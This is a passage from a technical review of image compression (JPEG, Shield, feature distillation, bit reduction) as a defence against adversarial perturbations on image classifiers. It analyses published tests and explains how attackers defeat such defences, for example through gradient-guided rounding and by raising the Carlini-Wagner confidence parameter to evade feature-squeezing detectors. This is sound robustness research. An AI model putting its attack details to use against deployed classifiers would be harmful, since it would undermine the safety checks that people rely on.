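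They then used curvature alone to guess the original labels of ImageNet pictures that DeepFool had altered, and were right for 92% of pictures on GoogLeNet, 88% on CaffeNet and 74% on VGG-19. On GoogLeNet, the same method became worse at detecting altered pictures when they multiplied the perturbations by 2 or 5. This fits the idea that the helpful curvature is local.

Roth and colleagues describe a similar shape. When they averaged predictions over random directions around PGD examples, the adversarial region looked like a narrow cone surrounded by the correct class. Dziedzic and Krishnan used the eigenvalues of the second derivatives of the network's output to measure its curvature, and found that it curved about ten times as strongly around adversarial images as around originals. This is weaker evidence about the boundary's shape, because a network's confidence is almost constant around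 an image it classifies easily and changes quickly near any boundary, whether the boundary is flat or curved.

Other results suggest that the boundary is flat. Ford and colleagues compared the distance to the nearest error they could find with the noise level that gave a 1% error rate. For most images, the two were related almost as they would be in a linear classifier. A boundary curved like the one in the table would make clean images nearly immune to such noise. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) likewise shows that a classifier whose boundary has low curvature can resist random noise well but attacks poorly.

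The two sets of results may describe different parts of the boundary. Ford and colleagues found that adding noise with σ = 0.08 to a picture of a panda produced the label "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of cases. If the boundary were flat, that rate would put it about 0.25 from the image, and a targeted attack found an error at a similar distance, 0.19. But an untargeted attack found the label "indri" (a lemur) at a distance of only 0.024. If the boundary there were flat, 38% of the noisy copies would have crossed it, yet the example of a noise error that Ford and colleagues chose to show was the rare poodle. The error region nearest to an image, which a minimum-norm attack looks for, may therefore be much narrower than the regions that random noise finds. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows that slices through the same boundary can look flat or highly curved, depending on their direction.

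Curvature is thus a plausible explanation for why noise works, and JPEG probably works through both curvature and partial removal of the perturbation. None of these experiments measures how much each contributes to recovery after JPEG.

### Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency?

The usual explanation for JPEG's success is that it quantises high frequencies most heavily. Das and colleagues state that the noise from DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack lies in those frequencies. If so, compression would remove most of the attack and leave most of the picture.

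Some early evidence suggests that frequency matters. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014), Gu and Rigazio restored more adversarial examples by blurring images, which removes high frequencies, than by adding noise to the input and the hidden layers of a convolutional network. In Dziedzic and Krishnan's later tests, however, noise worked about as well as a filter that removes high frequencies. Since noise adds high frequencies, removing them can't be essential.

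Direct measurements don't support the general claim either. Liu and colleagues found that FGSM perturbations of ImageNet pictures were spread almost randomly over all 64 DCT frequencies. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found that PGD perturbations were also spread evenly for a normally trained network, but shifted towards low frequencies for a network trained on adversarial examples. Photographs contain mostly low frequencies, so an evenly spread perturbation has a larger share of high frequencies than the picture does, which may be how the claim arose.

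In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) argue that the answer depends mainly on the dataset. They calculated which DCT frequencies had the greatest effect on a network's output during a PGD attack. These were high frequencies on CIFAR-10 but low to middle frequencies on ImageNet and its smaller version, TinyImageNet. The same pattern appeared with other network designs and L2 attacks.

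A second experiment supports this. Maiya and colleagues trained networks on images after randomly deleting 90% of the content in the lowest quarter of frequencies. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 network could evidently classify images using higher frequencies, which gives an attacker a reason to alter those frequencies.

Maiya and colleagues also attribute the popularity of the high-frequency claim to the early success of blurring and JPEG, mostly on CIFAR-10. Removing low frequencies to see whether the attack disappears isn't informative, because low frequencies carry much of what identifies the object. An attack can avoid high frequencies, though. When they restricted PGD to chosen frequencies, they still found effective low-frequency perturbations, which people could not see on the larger datasets. They also cite earlier low-frequency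 attacks by Sharma and colleagues that often succeeded against defended networks.

Newer papers differ on how much the dataset matters. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) attributes the distribution of perturbations across frequencies to both the dataset and the network's bias towards certain frequencies. In its tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, perturbations remained harmful after a filter removed either their high or their low frequencies. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) reports that the disturbance is largest in the upper part of the low-frequency range for ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and for four network designs. It compares clean and altered images within each frequency band, whereas Maiya and colleagues measured the network's sensitivity, so the results aren't strictly comparable.

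Most of these measurements also concern FGSM and PGD under the L-infinity norm. Maiya and colleagues note that taking the sign of the gradient, as both attacks do, turns some low-frequency content into high-frequency content. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack don't take the sign, so their perturbations may contain less high-frequency content. The closest evidence on DeepFool is from Fawzi and colleagues, who found that, among the directions DeepFool favours, the most strongly curved look like small patches of stripes. Such patterns aren't confined to the highest frequencies.

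JPEG can undo a minimal perturbation even if the high-frequency claim is false, since removing a few per cent of the perturbation may be enough. The perturbation's distribution across frequencies matters more when the attack pushes the image deeper into the wrong class, because compression then has to remove a larger share of the perturbation. Against such attacks, JPEG should help most on networks that rely on fine detail, such as those trained on CIFAR-10, and least on adversarially trained networks, where the perturbations lie mainly in the frequencies that JPEG preserves.

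## How much accuracy does compression restore against minimal perturbations?

Compression restores nearly all of the accuracy lost to a minimum-norm attack when the attacker doesn't know it is being used. In the main test, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack each cut a classifier's accuracy from 76% to about 10%, and the lightest JPEG setting brought it back to 74%. Heavier compression gave no extra protection and caused more mistakes. It is less clear how much of the recovery is due to JPEG itself, because rounding pixel values to whole numbers may undo many of the same attacks.

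### The main test: 50,000 photographs

For their 2018 *Shield* paper, Das and colleagues attacked ResNet-v2 50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. They used the CleverHans versions of both attacks and set κ to zero, so an attack succeeded if the wrong class won by any margin. The attacker did not know about the defence.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for JPEG and two common methods of removing noise from pictures. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. Total variation denoising reduces the differences between neighbouring pixels while keeping the picture close to the original. A higher weight here means milder smoothing.

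| Treatment | No attack | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.59 | 10.29 | 9.78 |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 74.95 | 74.37 | 74.41 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 74.83 | 74.43 | 74.36 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 74.23 | 73.92 | 73.88 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 72.32 | 71.86 | 71.91 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.72 | 67.32 | 67.34 |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 window | 71.05 | 70.44 | 70.42 |
| Median filter, 5 by 5 window | 58.48 | 58.19 | 58.06 |
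| Total variation denoising, weight 10 | 69.14 | 68.69 | 68.74 |
| Total variation denoising, weight 40 | 73.31 | 72.90 | 72.91 |
| Shield | 72.11 | 71.85 | 71.88 |

According to the paper's abstract, its methods eliminate up to 98% of these attacks, a figure that measures the share of lost accuracy recovered. DeepFool lowered the network's accuracy from 75.59% to 9.78%, a loss of 65.81 points. Plain JPEG compression at quality 100 raised it to 74.41%, recovering 64.63 points, or 98.2% of the loss. The same calculation for the full Shield defence gives 94%.

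Some or all of the 9.78% accuracy without a defence may come from DeepFool correcting the network's mistakes rather than from failed attacks. The network had mislabelled 24.4% of the images before the attack, and DeepFool sometimes changes a wrong label to the right one. If it did so for two in five of these images, that would account for the full 9.78%.

With JPEG compression, accuracy on attacked images differs from accuracy on equally compressed clean images by 0.3 to 0.6 points at every quality factor that Das and colleagues tried. At quality 20, accuracy is about 67% with or without an attack. The lightest compression already removes almost all of the attack's effect, so heavier compression has almost nothing left to restore and only discards detail that the classifier needs.

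Median filtering and total variation denoising leave a similarly small difference between accuracy on clean and attacked images, 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. They do worse than JPEG only because they damage clean images more. At their best settings, median filtering reached 70.4% accuracy on attacked images and total variation denoising reached 72.9%, compared with 74.4% for JPEG.

Because the defender has to compress every input, lost accuracy on clean images matters even if attacks are rare. JPEG at quality 100 lowers accuracy by 0.64 points on clean images and raises it by 64.6 points on DeepFool images, so it improves overall accuracy once about 1% of inputs are DeepFool images. At quality 20, it lowers accuracy on clean images by 7.9 points, and the share of DeepFool images needed to offset that loss rises to 12%.

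Other networks can be more sensitive to compression. Liu and colleagues found that JPEG reduced Inception v3's accuracy on clean images from 78% to 74% at quality 75, 68% at quality 20 and 61% at quality 10. MobileNet, a small network for phones, lost about 8 percentage points at quality 50, while ResNet-v2 50 lost 3.3.

### Why does even quality 100 work?

At quality 100, every entry in JPEG's quantisation table is 1, so the encoder only rounds the frequency coefficients to whole numbers. This barely quantises high frequencies, yet it still restores 98% of the lost accuracy. That result fits poorly with Das and colleagues' explanation that quantisation destroys the high-frequency noise these attacks add. Two other steps in the process are more plausible causes of the recovery.

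*Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper by much the same team, also found the steepest fall in DeepFool's success at quality 100. It noted that JPEG reduces the resolution of the chroma channels by averaging colour at every quality setting, and suggested that DeepFool might alter chroma much more than brightness.

Chroma subsampling can work even if the perturbation does not favour chroma. Suppose the perturbation is fine-grained noise spread evenly over the brightness and two chroma channels. Averaging each 2 by 2 square of chroma values removes three quarters of the squared length in those channels, or half of the total squared length. This would move the image back by about half the length of the perturbation, while a typical DeepFool example needs to move back by only 2% to 10% of that length. Averaging would remove less of a smoother perturbation,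 but even a fifth of this effect could be enough.

The other candidate is the conversion to 8-bit pixel values, which an ordinary JPEG encoder requires. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, analysed what this rounding does to an image whose original pixel values are whole numbers. Any change smaller than half a step disappears, and one between half a step and one and a half steps becomes a full step. They calculated that rounding shortens a perturbation in a random direction, on average, when its root-mean-square change is below about 0.28 of a step, and lengthens it otherwise.

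The perturbations in the *Shield* tests were close to that threshold. If the images have a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5, the reported sizes correspond to a root-mean-square change of about 0.26 of a step for DeepFool and 0.32 for Carlini-Wagner. If the individual changes also follow a normal distribution and the perturbation is perpendicular to the decision boundary, rounding would erase 95% of DeepFool's changes and 88% of Carlini-Wagner's. Rounding enlarges the changes that survive, which makes up for part of the loss, but DeepFool's perturbation would still lose about 54% of its movement towards the boundary and Carlini-Wagner's about 27%. Both losses are far more than a minimal perturbation can undergo and still cross the boundary.

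In tests of ResNet-18 on 1,000 ImageNet images, Bonnet and colleagues found that rounding alone defeated the Carlini-Wagner attack and a finely tuned L2 version of PGD. Bu and colleagues similarly found that rounding alone undid most DeepFool examples.

Larger perturbations survive rounding better. When Zhang and colleagues limited the Carlini-Wagner attack to 100 steps, it found ImageNet perturbations with a mean length of 1.37, and rounding undid almost none of them. That length is a root-mean-square change of about two thirds of a pixel-value step, twice the size in the *Shield* tests. By the same calculation as above, rounding a perturbation of this size adds noise but does not weaken it on average.

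Whether rounding explains the *Shield* results depends on how the program stored the attacked images. According to the instructions Das and colleagues published with their code, the program saves these images and reloads them for both the defence and the evaluation. It is unclear from the instructions whether the saved pixel values are fractional or whole numbers. If they are whole numbers, the 10% accuracy without a defence already includes the effect of rounding, and the recovery is due to JPEG. If they are fractional, rounding happens only when the defence is applied, and any accuracy that rounding restores is attributed to JPEG.

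The low accuracy itself suggests that the images had fractional pixel values. If the program had rounded them before measuring the 10% accuracy, many should already have regained the right label, judging by the results of Bu and colleagues.

ResNet-v2 50 received images resized to 299 by 299 pixels, and resizing produces fractional pixel values unless the program rounds them afterwards. If the clean image has fractional values, rounding adds a random error instead of removing small perturbations. This error is so weak that it should restore few labels on its own. The *Shield* results include no test of rounding without JPEG, so they cannot separate the effect of rounding from that of chroma averaging.

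An attacker can stop rounding from undoing the attack by choosing carefully which way to round. Bonnet and colleagues allow each pixel value to be rounded up or down, and use the gradient to find the values where this choice most helps the wrong class for the least added distance. They then search for the smallest set of choices that keeps the wrong label, which took at most 18 extra runs of the network in their tests. In one example, plain rounding turned an adversarial picture back into a "street sign", while careful rounding kept the label "doormat" and increased the root-mean-square change from 0.23 to 0.32 of a step. On ResNet-18, the method preserved almost all of the attacks' success. *DMS* (2024) also uses gradients to decide how to round. Any protection from rounding alone therefore disappears once the attacker prepares a proper image file, even if the attacker knows nothing about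 JPEG.

### What Shield adds to plain JPEG

Shield combines three changes to the basic compression defence:

- **Random quality.** It divides the image into the usual blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and compresses each with a quality factor drawn at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80.
- **Retraining.** Das and colleagues retrained ResNet-v2 50 on compressed images, which they call "vaccination". This produced a separate network for each quality factor, and each network did best on images compressed at its own quality.
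- **Voting.** Four of these networks, trained at qualities 20, 40, 60 and 80, each label the image, and the majority decides.

These additions do not help against minimal perturbations. Shield reached 71.9%, about the same as plain JPEG at quality 50 and 2.5 points below JPEG at quality 100. Its advantage appears against fixed-budget attacks, whose perturbations are far larger. The next table gives accuracy in per cent for two such attacks with ε = 4 on the 0-to-255 scale.

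| Treatment | No attack | Iterated FGSM | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.59 | 7.49 | 18.40 |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 74.95 | 52.52 | 44.00 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 72.32 | 61.47 | 50.53 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.72 | 62.43 | 55.81 |
| Shield | 72.11 | 65.63 | 59.29 |

Heavier compression removes more of a minimal-perturbation attack but lowers accuracy on clean images. Shield is more accurate than JPEG at quality 20 on both attacked and clean images. Most of the gain probably comes from retraining, which Das and colleagues report added more than 7 points against large perturbations. Some of it may arise because the attacker had the weights of the original network but not those of the retrained ones. An attack made for one network often works less well on another, with or without compression.

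The number of votes makes little difference. Das and colleagues also tried eight retrained networks with one vote each, and the same eight networks voting at eight quality factors each, for 64 votes. Against FGSM with ε = 4, accuracy was 59.3% with Shield's four votes, 59.9% with eight and 60.1% with 64. On clean images, it was 72.1%, 73.5% and 73.9%.

Random quality is meant instead to make the compression harder for an attacker to predict. An attacker who is unaware of the compression doesn't try to predict it, so these tests cannot show whether the randomness works. Cornelius and colleagues later re-examined Shield against attackers with other kinds of knowledge.

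Compression itself is fast. On a desktop computer with a four-core processor, JPEG took at most 107 seconds for all 50,000 images, or about 2 milliseconds each. It was at least 14 times faster than the median filter and 22 times faster than total variation denoising. Shield's random-quality version took 150 seconds. These times exclude classification, for which Shield runs four networks instead of one.

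### Tests on other networks

Das and colleagues also tested the images they had made for ResNet-v2 50 on two other networks, Inception-v4 and ResNet-v2 101. They did not retrain the networks, and they report the best JPEG result across quality factors.

| Network | Clean, no JPEG | Clean, JPEG | Carlini-Wagner, JPEG | DeepFool, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 80.2 | 79.05 | 79.00 | 78.91 |
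| ResNet-v2 101 | 77.0 | 76.48 | 76.20 | 76.19 |

These numbers look as good as those in the main test, but they are weaker evidence that compression helps because the paper gives no accuracy for the same attacked images without JPEG. A perturbation that barely crosses one network's decision boundary may not cross another's, which would leave little for JPEG to repair. Random-quality compression alone, without retraining or voting, gave about 76% accuracy on Inception-v4 and 74% on ResNet-v2 101, around 3 points lower than with light JPEG.

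The team also entered a simpler version in a 2017 competition on adversarial defences. This version combined votes at JPEG qualities 90, 80 and 70, without randomising the quality or retraining the model, and came 16th out of more than 100 entries.

All of these networks are convolutional and date from 2018 or earlier, so the exact percentages should not be applied to current classifiers. JPEG compression is still available as a ready-made defence. HEART's *How to Create Defenses*, a guide to a software toolkit for testing models, presents it as a preprocessing defence and adversarial training as the "gold standard".

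### Smaller images: the 2017 tests

*Keeping the Bad Guys Out* used much smaller images, from CIFAR-10 and the German traffic sign dataset GTSRB. It introduced the retraining idea, with a larger ensemble than Shield's. Nine networks, retrained on images compressed at qualities from 100 down to 20, each classified nine compressed copies of the input, giving 81 votes in total. The attacker targeted the original network.

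| Dataset | Original network, clean | Original network, DeepFool | 81 votes, clean | 81 votes, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.88 | 27.44 | 83.19 | 82.71 |
| GTSRB | 97.83 | 68.19 | 98.59 | 91.70 |

The defence recovered 99.7% of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 79% on the traffic signs. It did not reduce clean accuracy on either dataset, so retraining and voting can make up for the accuracy lost to compression.

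The attack in the GTSRB test was suspiciously weak. DeepFool normally changes almost every label, yet the network still labelled 68% of the attacked signs correctly. Attacks that accidentally corrected the network's mistakes can't explain this, since it had mislabelled only 2.2% of the signs before the attack. Das and colleagues restricted the attacks to settings that left no obvious signs of manipulation, which may have stopped many of them too early. Rounding may also have undone some attacks before the images reached the network. Whatever the cause, the test does not show how well compression works on traffic signs when DeepFool is fully successful.

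The 2017 tests also show that small images tolerate less compression. On CIFAR-10, lowering the JPEG quality factor at first undid more attacks, but below a certain level errors rose again. Das and colleagues attribute this to JPEG's own distortions, which matter more in a 32-by-32-pixel image. The traffic sign images, at 48 by 48 pixels, were less affected.

### A quantisation table designed for classifiers

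JPEG's standard quantisation table preserves what people notice, which may differ from what a classifier needs. Liu and colleagues therefore designed a new table for a defence they call feature distillation. They measured how much each of the 64 DCT coefficients varied across ordinary photographs and assumed that the most variable ones carried the most useful information. Their table gives the 15 most variable coefficients a step size of 20 and the other 49 a step size of 30.

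The new table quantizes some low frequencies more coarsely than the standard table at quality factor 50, and the highest frequencies much more finely. This fits the paper's finding that FGSM perturbations spread across all frequencies, because the standard table quantizes low frequencies too finely to remove the part of the perturbation that lies there.

The test used MobileNet and 100 ImageNet pictures that the network had labelled correctly, so full recovery would mean 100% accuracy. Clean accuracy comes from the full set of 1,000 pictures that included these 100. The comparison includes two methods from Guo and colleagues: image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from small patches of other pictures, and total variation minimisation, which drops random pixels and fills in a smooth image. It also includes a reduction from 8 to 5 bits per pixel value.

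| Defence | Clean accuracy | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner L2 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 | 11 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 5-bit pixel values | 69.4 | 21 | 68 | 0.04 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 69 | 9 | 68 | 0.11 |
| Image quilting | 63.5 | 47 | 50 | 32.47 |
| Total variation minimisation | 60 | 68 | 77 | 38.89 |
| Feature distillation, one pass | 68.5 | 63 | 86 | 0.16 |

With one pass, feature distillation restored more Carlini-Wagner examples than any other method in the table and lowered clean accuracy by only one point. Quantising the image a second time raised the average over six attacks from 56% to about 91%, and recovery from the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack to almost 100%. However, the two-pass version requires the defender to quantise the image before the attacker alters it, for example inside the camera, which rules out most cases where the attacker supplies the image.

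JPEG at a quality factor of 90 restored none of the accuracy lost to DeepFool in Liu and colleagues' test, compared with 98% in *Shield*. The most likely reason for the difference is a stronger attack, since an example that stops 2% past the boundary should not withstand JPEG so completely. Liu and colleagues do not state the overshoot or the confidence parameter they used. They may also have rounded the attacked images before measuring the 11%, which would have left only examples that rounding could not undo. Their test used a different network and only 100 images, far fewer than *Shield*, but it shows that compression cannot always remove a perturbation made with DeepFool.

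### Fewer bits per pixel

The 5-bit method in the table comes from feature squeezing, a defence by Xu, Evans and Qi that combines several simple ways of reducing the information in an image. An 8-bit value has 256 levels and a 5-bit value has 32, so neighbouring 5-bit levels are about eight of the original steps apart.

This coarser rounding affects a perturbation differently from rounding to 8 bits. An 8-bit image's original pixel values are already on the 8-bit levels, so rounding to 8 bits removes small changes completely. Those values are rarely on the 5-bit levels, so rounding to 5 bits removes most small changes but makes a few much larger, as with evenly spread DCT coefficients. On average, the perturbation keeps its strength. That may be why the method restored so few DeepFool examples in the tests by Liu and colleagues, though it does not explain the much better result against Carlini-Wagner.

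*QuSecNets* (2018) gives two examples of the unpredictable effects that fixed quantisation levels can have. A network labelled an altered CIFAR-10 picture of an airplane as a ship with 90% confidence, and quantising the input restored the correct label with 70% confidence. But when FGSM altered a handwritten 3 so that the network classified it as an 8, quantisation raised confidence in the wrong label from 46% to 52%.

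### Compressing the background more than the object

Another approach varies the compression within the picture. Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that attacks do not concentrate their changes on the object that determines the label, so their encoder compresses the background heavily and the object lightly. The result is an ordinary JPEG file that any decoder can open.

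The encoder finds the object using a second neural network that maps the important regions of an image. The attack can also mislead this network and make it protect regions that support the wrong label. Prakash and colleagues reduce this risk by adding small random noise to the image and to the network's internal values, then averaging the resulting maps.

On 300 ImageNet pictures classified by ResNet-50, average accuracy over several attacks was 52% with standard JPEG at its best setting, 65% with a single map and 82% with averaged maps. The attacks included DeepFool but not Carlini-Wagner. Prakash and colleagues scaled every perturbation to a root-mean-square change of 0.02, about twenty times DeepFool's size in the *Shield* tests. Perturbations that large are no longer minimal, which probably explains why standard JPEG did so much worse than the 74% it reached in those tests. The benefit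 of treating object and background differently was therefore shown for larger perturbations. Light JPEG had already left almost nothing to improve against DeepFool at its default strength.

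## What changes when the attacker raises the confidence parameter?

The tests in which JPEG restored nearly all the lost accuracy used attacks that stop at the decision boundary or just past it. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a confidence parameter, κ, and raising it pushes the image further into the wrong class. An attacker can do this without knowing anything about the defence, and compression must then remove a much larger share of the perturbation to restore the right label.

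### A margin measured in logits

In the attack's objective, the term f decreases as the target class's score rises relative to the highest-scoring other class, and κ sets the lead at which f stops decreasing. At κ = 0 this happens when the target draws level, and at κ = 5 when it leads by 5. The attack still looks for the smallest perturbation that meets its condition, but raising κ above 0 moves that condition from the decision boundary to a surface beyond it, where the target leads by exactly κ. In the untargeted version, the highest-scoring wrong class must lead the original class by κ.

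Softmax turns a logit difference of κ into a probability ratio of e^κ. At κ = 5, the wrong class is about 148 times as probable as the runner-up. At κ = 10 the ratio is about 22,000, and at κ = 20 it is nearly 500 million.

The effect of a given κ depends on the scale of the network's logits. If a developer multiplied all of a network's logits by 100, every label, boundary and minimal perturbation would stay the same, but a lead of 5 would correspond to a lead of 0.05 on the original network. Defensive distillation has a similar effect. The distilled network that Carlini and Wagner attacked had logits about 80 times larger than the ordinary one, so κ = 5 would barely take an image past the decision boundary.

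### How much compression has to remove

In the earlier one-dimensional example, the right class leads by 20 and each unit of distance closes the gap by 5, so the boundary is 4 units away. With κ = 5, the attack has to shift the gap by 25 instead of 20, so the perturbation grows from 4 to 5. This puts the image 1 unit past the boundary, and compression must remove more than 20% of the perturbation to bring it back across. With DeepFool's 2% overshoot, removing just under 2% was enough.

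If m is the clean image's logit margin and s is the slope, the perturbation has length

(m + κ) / s,

and compression must remove more than κ / (m + κ) of it.

| κ | Length of the perturbation | Share that compression must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | almost none |
| 5 | 5 | 20% |
| 10 | 6 | 33% |
| 20 | 8 | 50% |
| 40 | 12 | 67% |

The share of the perturbation's effect that compression must remove to restore the label depends on κ relative to the clean margin. A picture that the network labels "whale" by a margin of only 1.7 is much harder to protect than one with a large margin. At κ = 5, compression would have to remove about 75% of the perturbation's effect. A codec that removes half of every perturbation's effect restores the label only if κ is smaller than the clean margin.

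Rounding also weakens longer perturbations less. Doubling the length of the Carlini-Wagner perturbations in the *Shield* tests would be enough to stop rounding from weakening them on average. In the linear model, the length doubles when κ equals the clean margin.

Real networks follow the formula only roughly. The slope can change along the way, a third class can become the runner-up, and some pixel values reach 0 or 1 and can't move any further. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (Sharma and Chen, 2018) provides a rough check. It reports results for the untargeted attack at several values of κ on 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, κ = 10 needed a mean L2 distance of 1.96, and the next three increases of 10 added 0.51, 0.55 and 0.57, which is close to a straight line. On CIFAR-10, raising κ from 10 to 30 added 0.44 to the distance, but the next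 two increases of 20 added 0.70 and 1.41. At κ = 70 the perturbation was 78% longer than a straight line through the first two points would predict, so high confidence can require a larger perturbation than the formula suggests.

### High-confidence examples transfer to other networks

Carlini and Wagner introduced the confidence parameter κ partly to make adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one network also fools another. They trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training data, attacked the first with κ between 0 and 40, and tested the resulting images on the second. The share of these images that fooled the second network rose linearly until κ = 20, then levelled off near 100%.

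They repeated the experiment with a second network trained by defensive distillation. The examples again transferred, but the success rate reached 100% only at κ = 40. The comparison between κ = 20 and κ = 40 is fair despite the distilled network's huge logits, because in both cases κ set the margin on the undistilled network that produced the examples.

A codec followed by a classifier is in effect another classifier with a different decision boundary, so an attacker who raises κ but doesn't know about the codec is running the same kind of transfer attack. The κ values of 20 and 40 don't apply to JPEG, because a codec also removes part of the perturbation and a second network does not. Carlini and Wagner recommend testing defences in general by making high-confidence examples on an unprotected model and showing that they fail on the protected one.

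Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, repeated the distillation test with a new attack. EAD, short for elastic-net attack, adds a second distance term to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

minimise c · f(x′) + β‖x′ − x‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖₂².

The L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, favours perturbations that change fewer pixel values. After each gradient step, the attack restores the original of any pixel value that differs from it by β or less, and reduces larger differences by β. With β = 0, the objective is the same as in the Carlini-Wagner attack.

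On ImageNet, EAD with β = 0.001 reduced the mean L1 norm from 232 to 69. The mean L2 norm rose from 0.71 to 1.56, and the largest change to any value rose from about 8 to 61 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. EAD therefore concentrates the change but increases its L2 norm.

In the transfer test, both attacks rarely fooled the distilled network at κ = 0. EAD reached nearly 99% at κ = 50, while the Carlini-Wagner attack peaked at nearly 88% at κ = 40. Chen and colleagues ran 1,000 optimiser steps for each value of c, a tenth as many as Carlini and Wagner used in their full search, which may explain why the Carlini-Wagner attack fell short of its original 100%.

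Iterated FGSM stayed below 2%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its lack of a confidence parameter, but their choice of budget probably mattered too. For each image they kept the smallest budget that changed the label, so an attack that normally uses a fixed budget stopped near the decision boundary.

Setting κ too high can reduce transfer. *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports the same test with another L2 attack and 9,000 MNIST examples for each value of κ. For random targets, transfer to the distilled network reached nearly 98%, but it declined once κ passed 50. Above that level, the attack often failed to reach the required margin even on the undefended network. Such attempts count as failures, even though a lower κ might have produced a usable example.

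### Feature squeezing fails as κ rises

Feature squeezing, the defence by Xu, Evans and Qi that includes reducing pixel values to 5 bits, shows how a higher κ affects a defence that discards detail. To detect adversarial examples, it runs the classifier on both the original input and a "squeezed" copy, which has fewer levels per pixel value or has been smoothed. It rejects the image if the two sets of probabilities differ by more than a threshold. The method relies on adversarial examples being fragile, since squeezing an image that has barely crossed the decision boundary sharply changes the classifier's output.

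*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reported a detection accuracy of 98.8% on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10. Sharma and Chen then tested a detector that combines several squeezers and flags an image if any of them changes the model's output too much. They set the thresholds to reject at most 5% of clean images and started at a confidence of κ = 10, the value used in the earlier feature-squeezing experiments. The table shows the share of untargeted attacks that evaded the detector and the mean L2 distance.

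| Dataset and κ | Carlini-Wagner: evaded | Carlini-Wagner: L2 | EAD: evaded | EAD: L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 | 0% | 1.96 | 24% | 2.29 |
| MNIST, 20 | 15% | 2.47 | 80% | 2.77 |
| MNIST, 30 | 64% | 3.02 | 95% | 3.26 |
| MNIST, 40 | 87% | 3.59 | 97% | 3.80 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 32% | 0.27 | 46% | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10, 30 | 78% | 0.71 | 78% | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 96% | 1.42 | 94% | 1.55 |
| CIFAR-10, 70 | 100% | 2.83 | 100% | 2.67 |

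The attacker adapted to the detector only by raising the confidence parameter, κ. An image deep inside the wrong class keeps its wrong label when squeezed, so the model's outputs before and after squeezing agree, much as they do for a clean image.

On CIFAR-10, EAD ties with the Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 30 and is slightly behind at κ = 50, so the figures don't support Sharma and Chen's claim that EAD does better in all cases. Comparing the attacks at equal κ also gives EAD an advantage in most rows, because its perturbations are usually longer. On MNIST, EAD still leads at a similar L2 distance. It evaded the detector 80% of the time at 2.77, compared with 64% for Carlini-Wagner at 3.02.

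On CIFAR-10, targeted attacks needed a higher confidence parameter (κ) than untargeted attacks to evade the detector. When the target was the least likely class, 6% of Carlini-Wagner examples evaded the detector at κ = 30, and 94% did at κ = 50. The perturbation at κ = 50 had a mean L2 norm of 2.13, about 50% larger than in the untargeted attack.

How much of this counts as a real failure depends on how large a change the attacker may make. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), the main paper on the defence, argues that success rates mean little if the attacker may change any pixel by any amount, and mentions 0.3 as an L-infinity limit that many papers accept. It raises this objection to an attack from *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) that took the squeezing into account.

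By that standard, the Carlini-Wagner examples on MNIST would not count, since their largest change averaged 0.57 at κ = 10 and 0.83 at κ = 40. But the limit suits attacks that spread their changes evenly. In MNIST tests by Chen and colleagues, the Carlini-Wagner attack exceeded it even at κ = 0, where the largest change averaged 0.38 for the easiest target. The objection is weaker for CIFAR-10, where the largest change at κ = 50 averaged 0.13, or about 33 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The mean L2 distance of 1.42 is a root-mean-square change of only six to seven steps, and Sharma and Chen judged the distortion in EAD examples at this setting to be minimal.

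Chen and colleagues note that ten detection methods had already failed to detect the Carlini-Wagner attack by 2017, so feature squeezing was not the only defence to fail.

None of the squeezers is a codec, so these percentages don't predict JPEG's performance, but they show that a defence can look strong at one value of κ and fail at a slightly higher one.

### Two test designs, two verdicts on JPEG

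Das and colleagues wrote that they set κ to zero in the *Shield* tests because larger values would take too much computation. Each additional value would have required another run over 50,000 photographs. But a larger κ does not necessarily make a single run longer. Sharma and Chen used the same search at every κ, with nine values of c and 1,000 steps for each, although only on small images.

Guo and colleagues also fixed κ at zero, but scaled up the finished perturbations to report accuracy at different attack strengths. Das and colleagues rejected this scaling because it contradicts the purpose of the attack.

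Scaling up a minimal perturbation does not give the most harmful perturbation of that length, because the attack chose its direction to reach the nearest boundary. Raising the confidence parameter κ makes the attack search again, this time for the smallest perturbation that causes a confident error. The problem with scaling does not justify testing a defence only against perturbations that barely change the label, because an attacker can go past the boundary and κ is part of the published attack.

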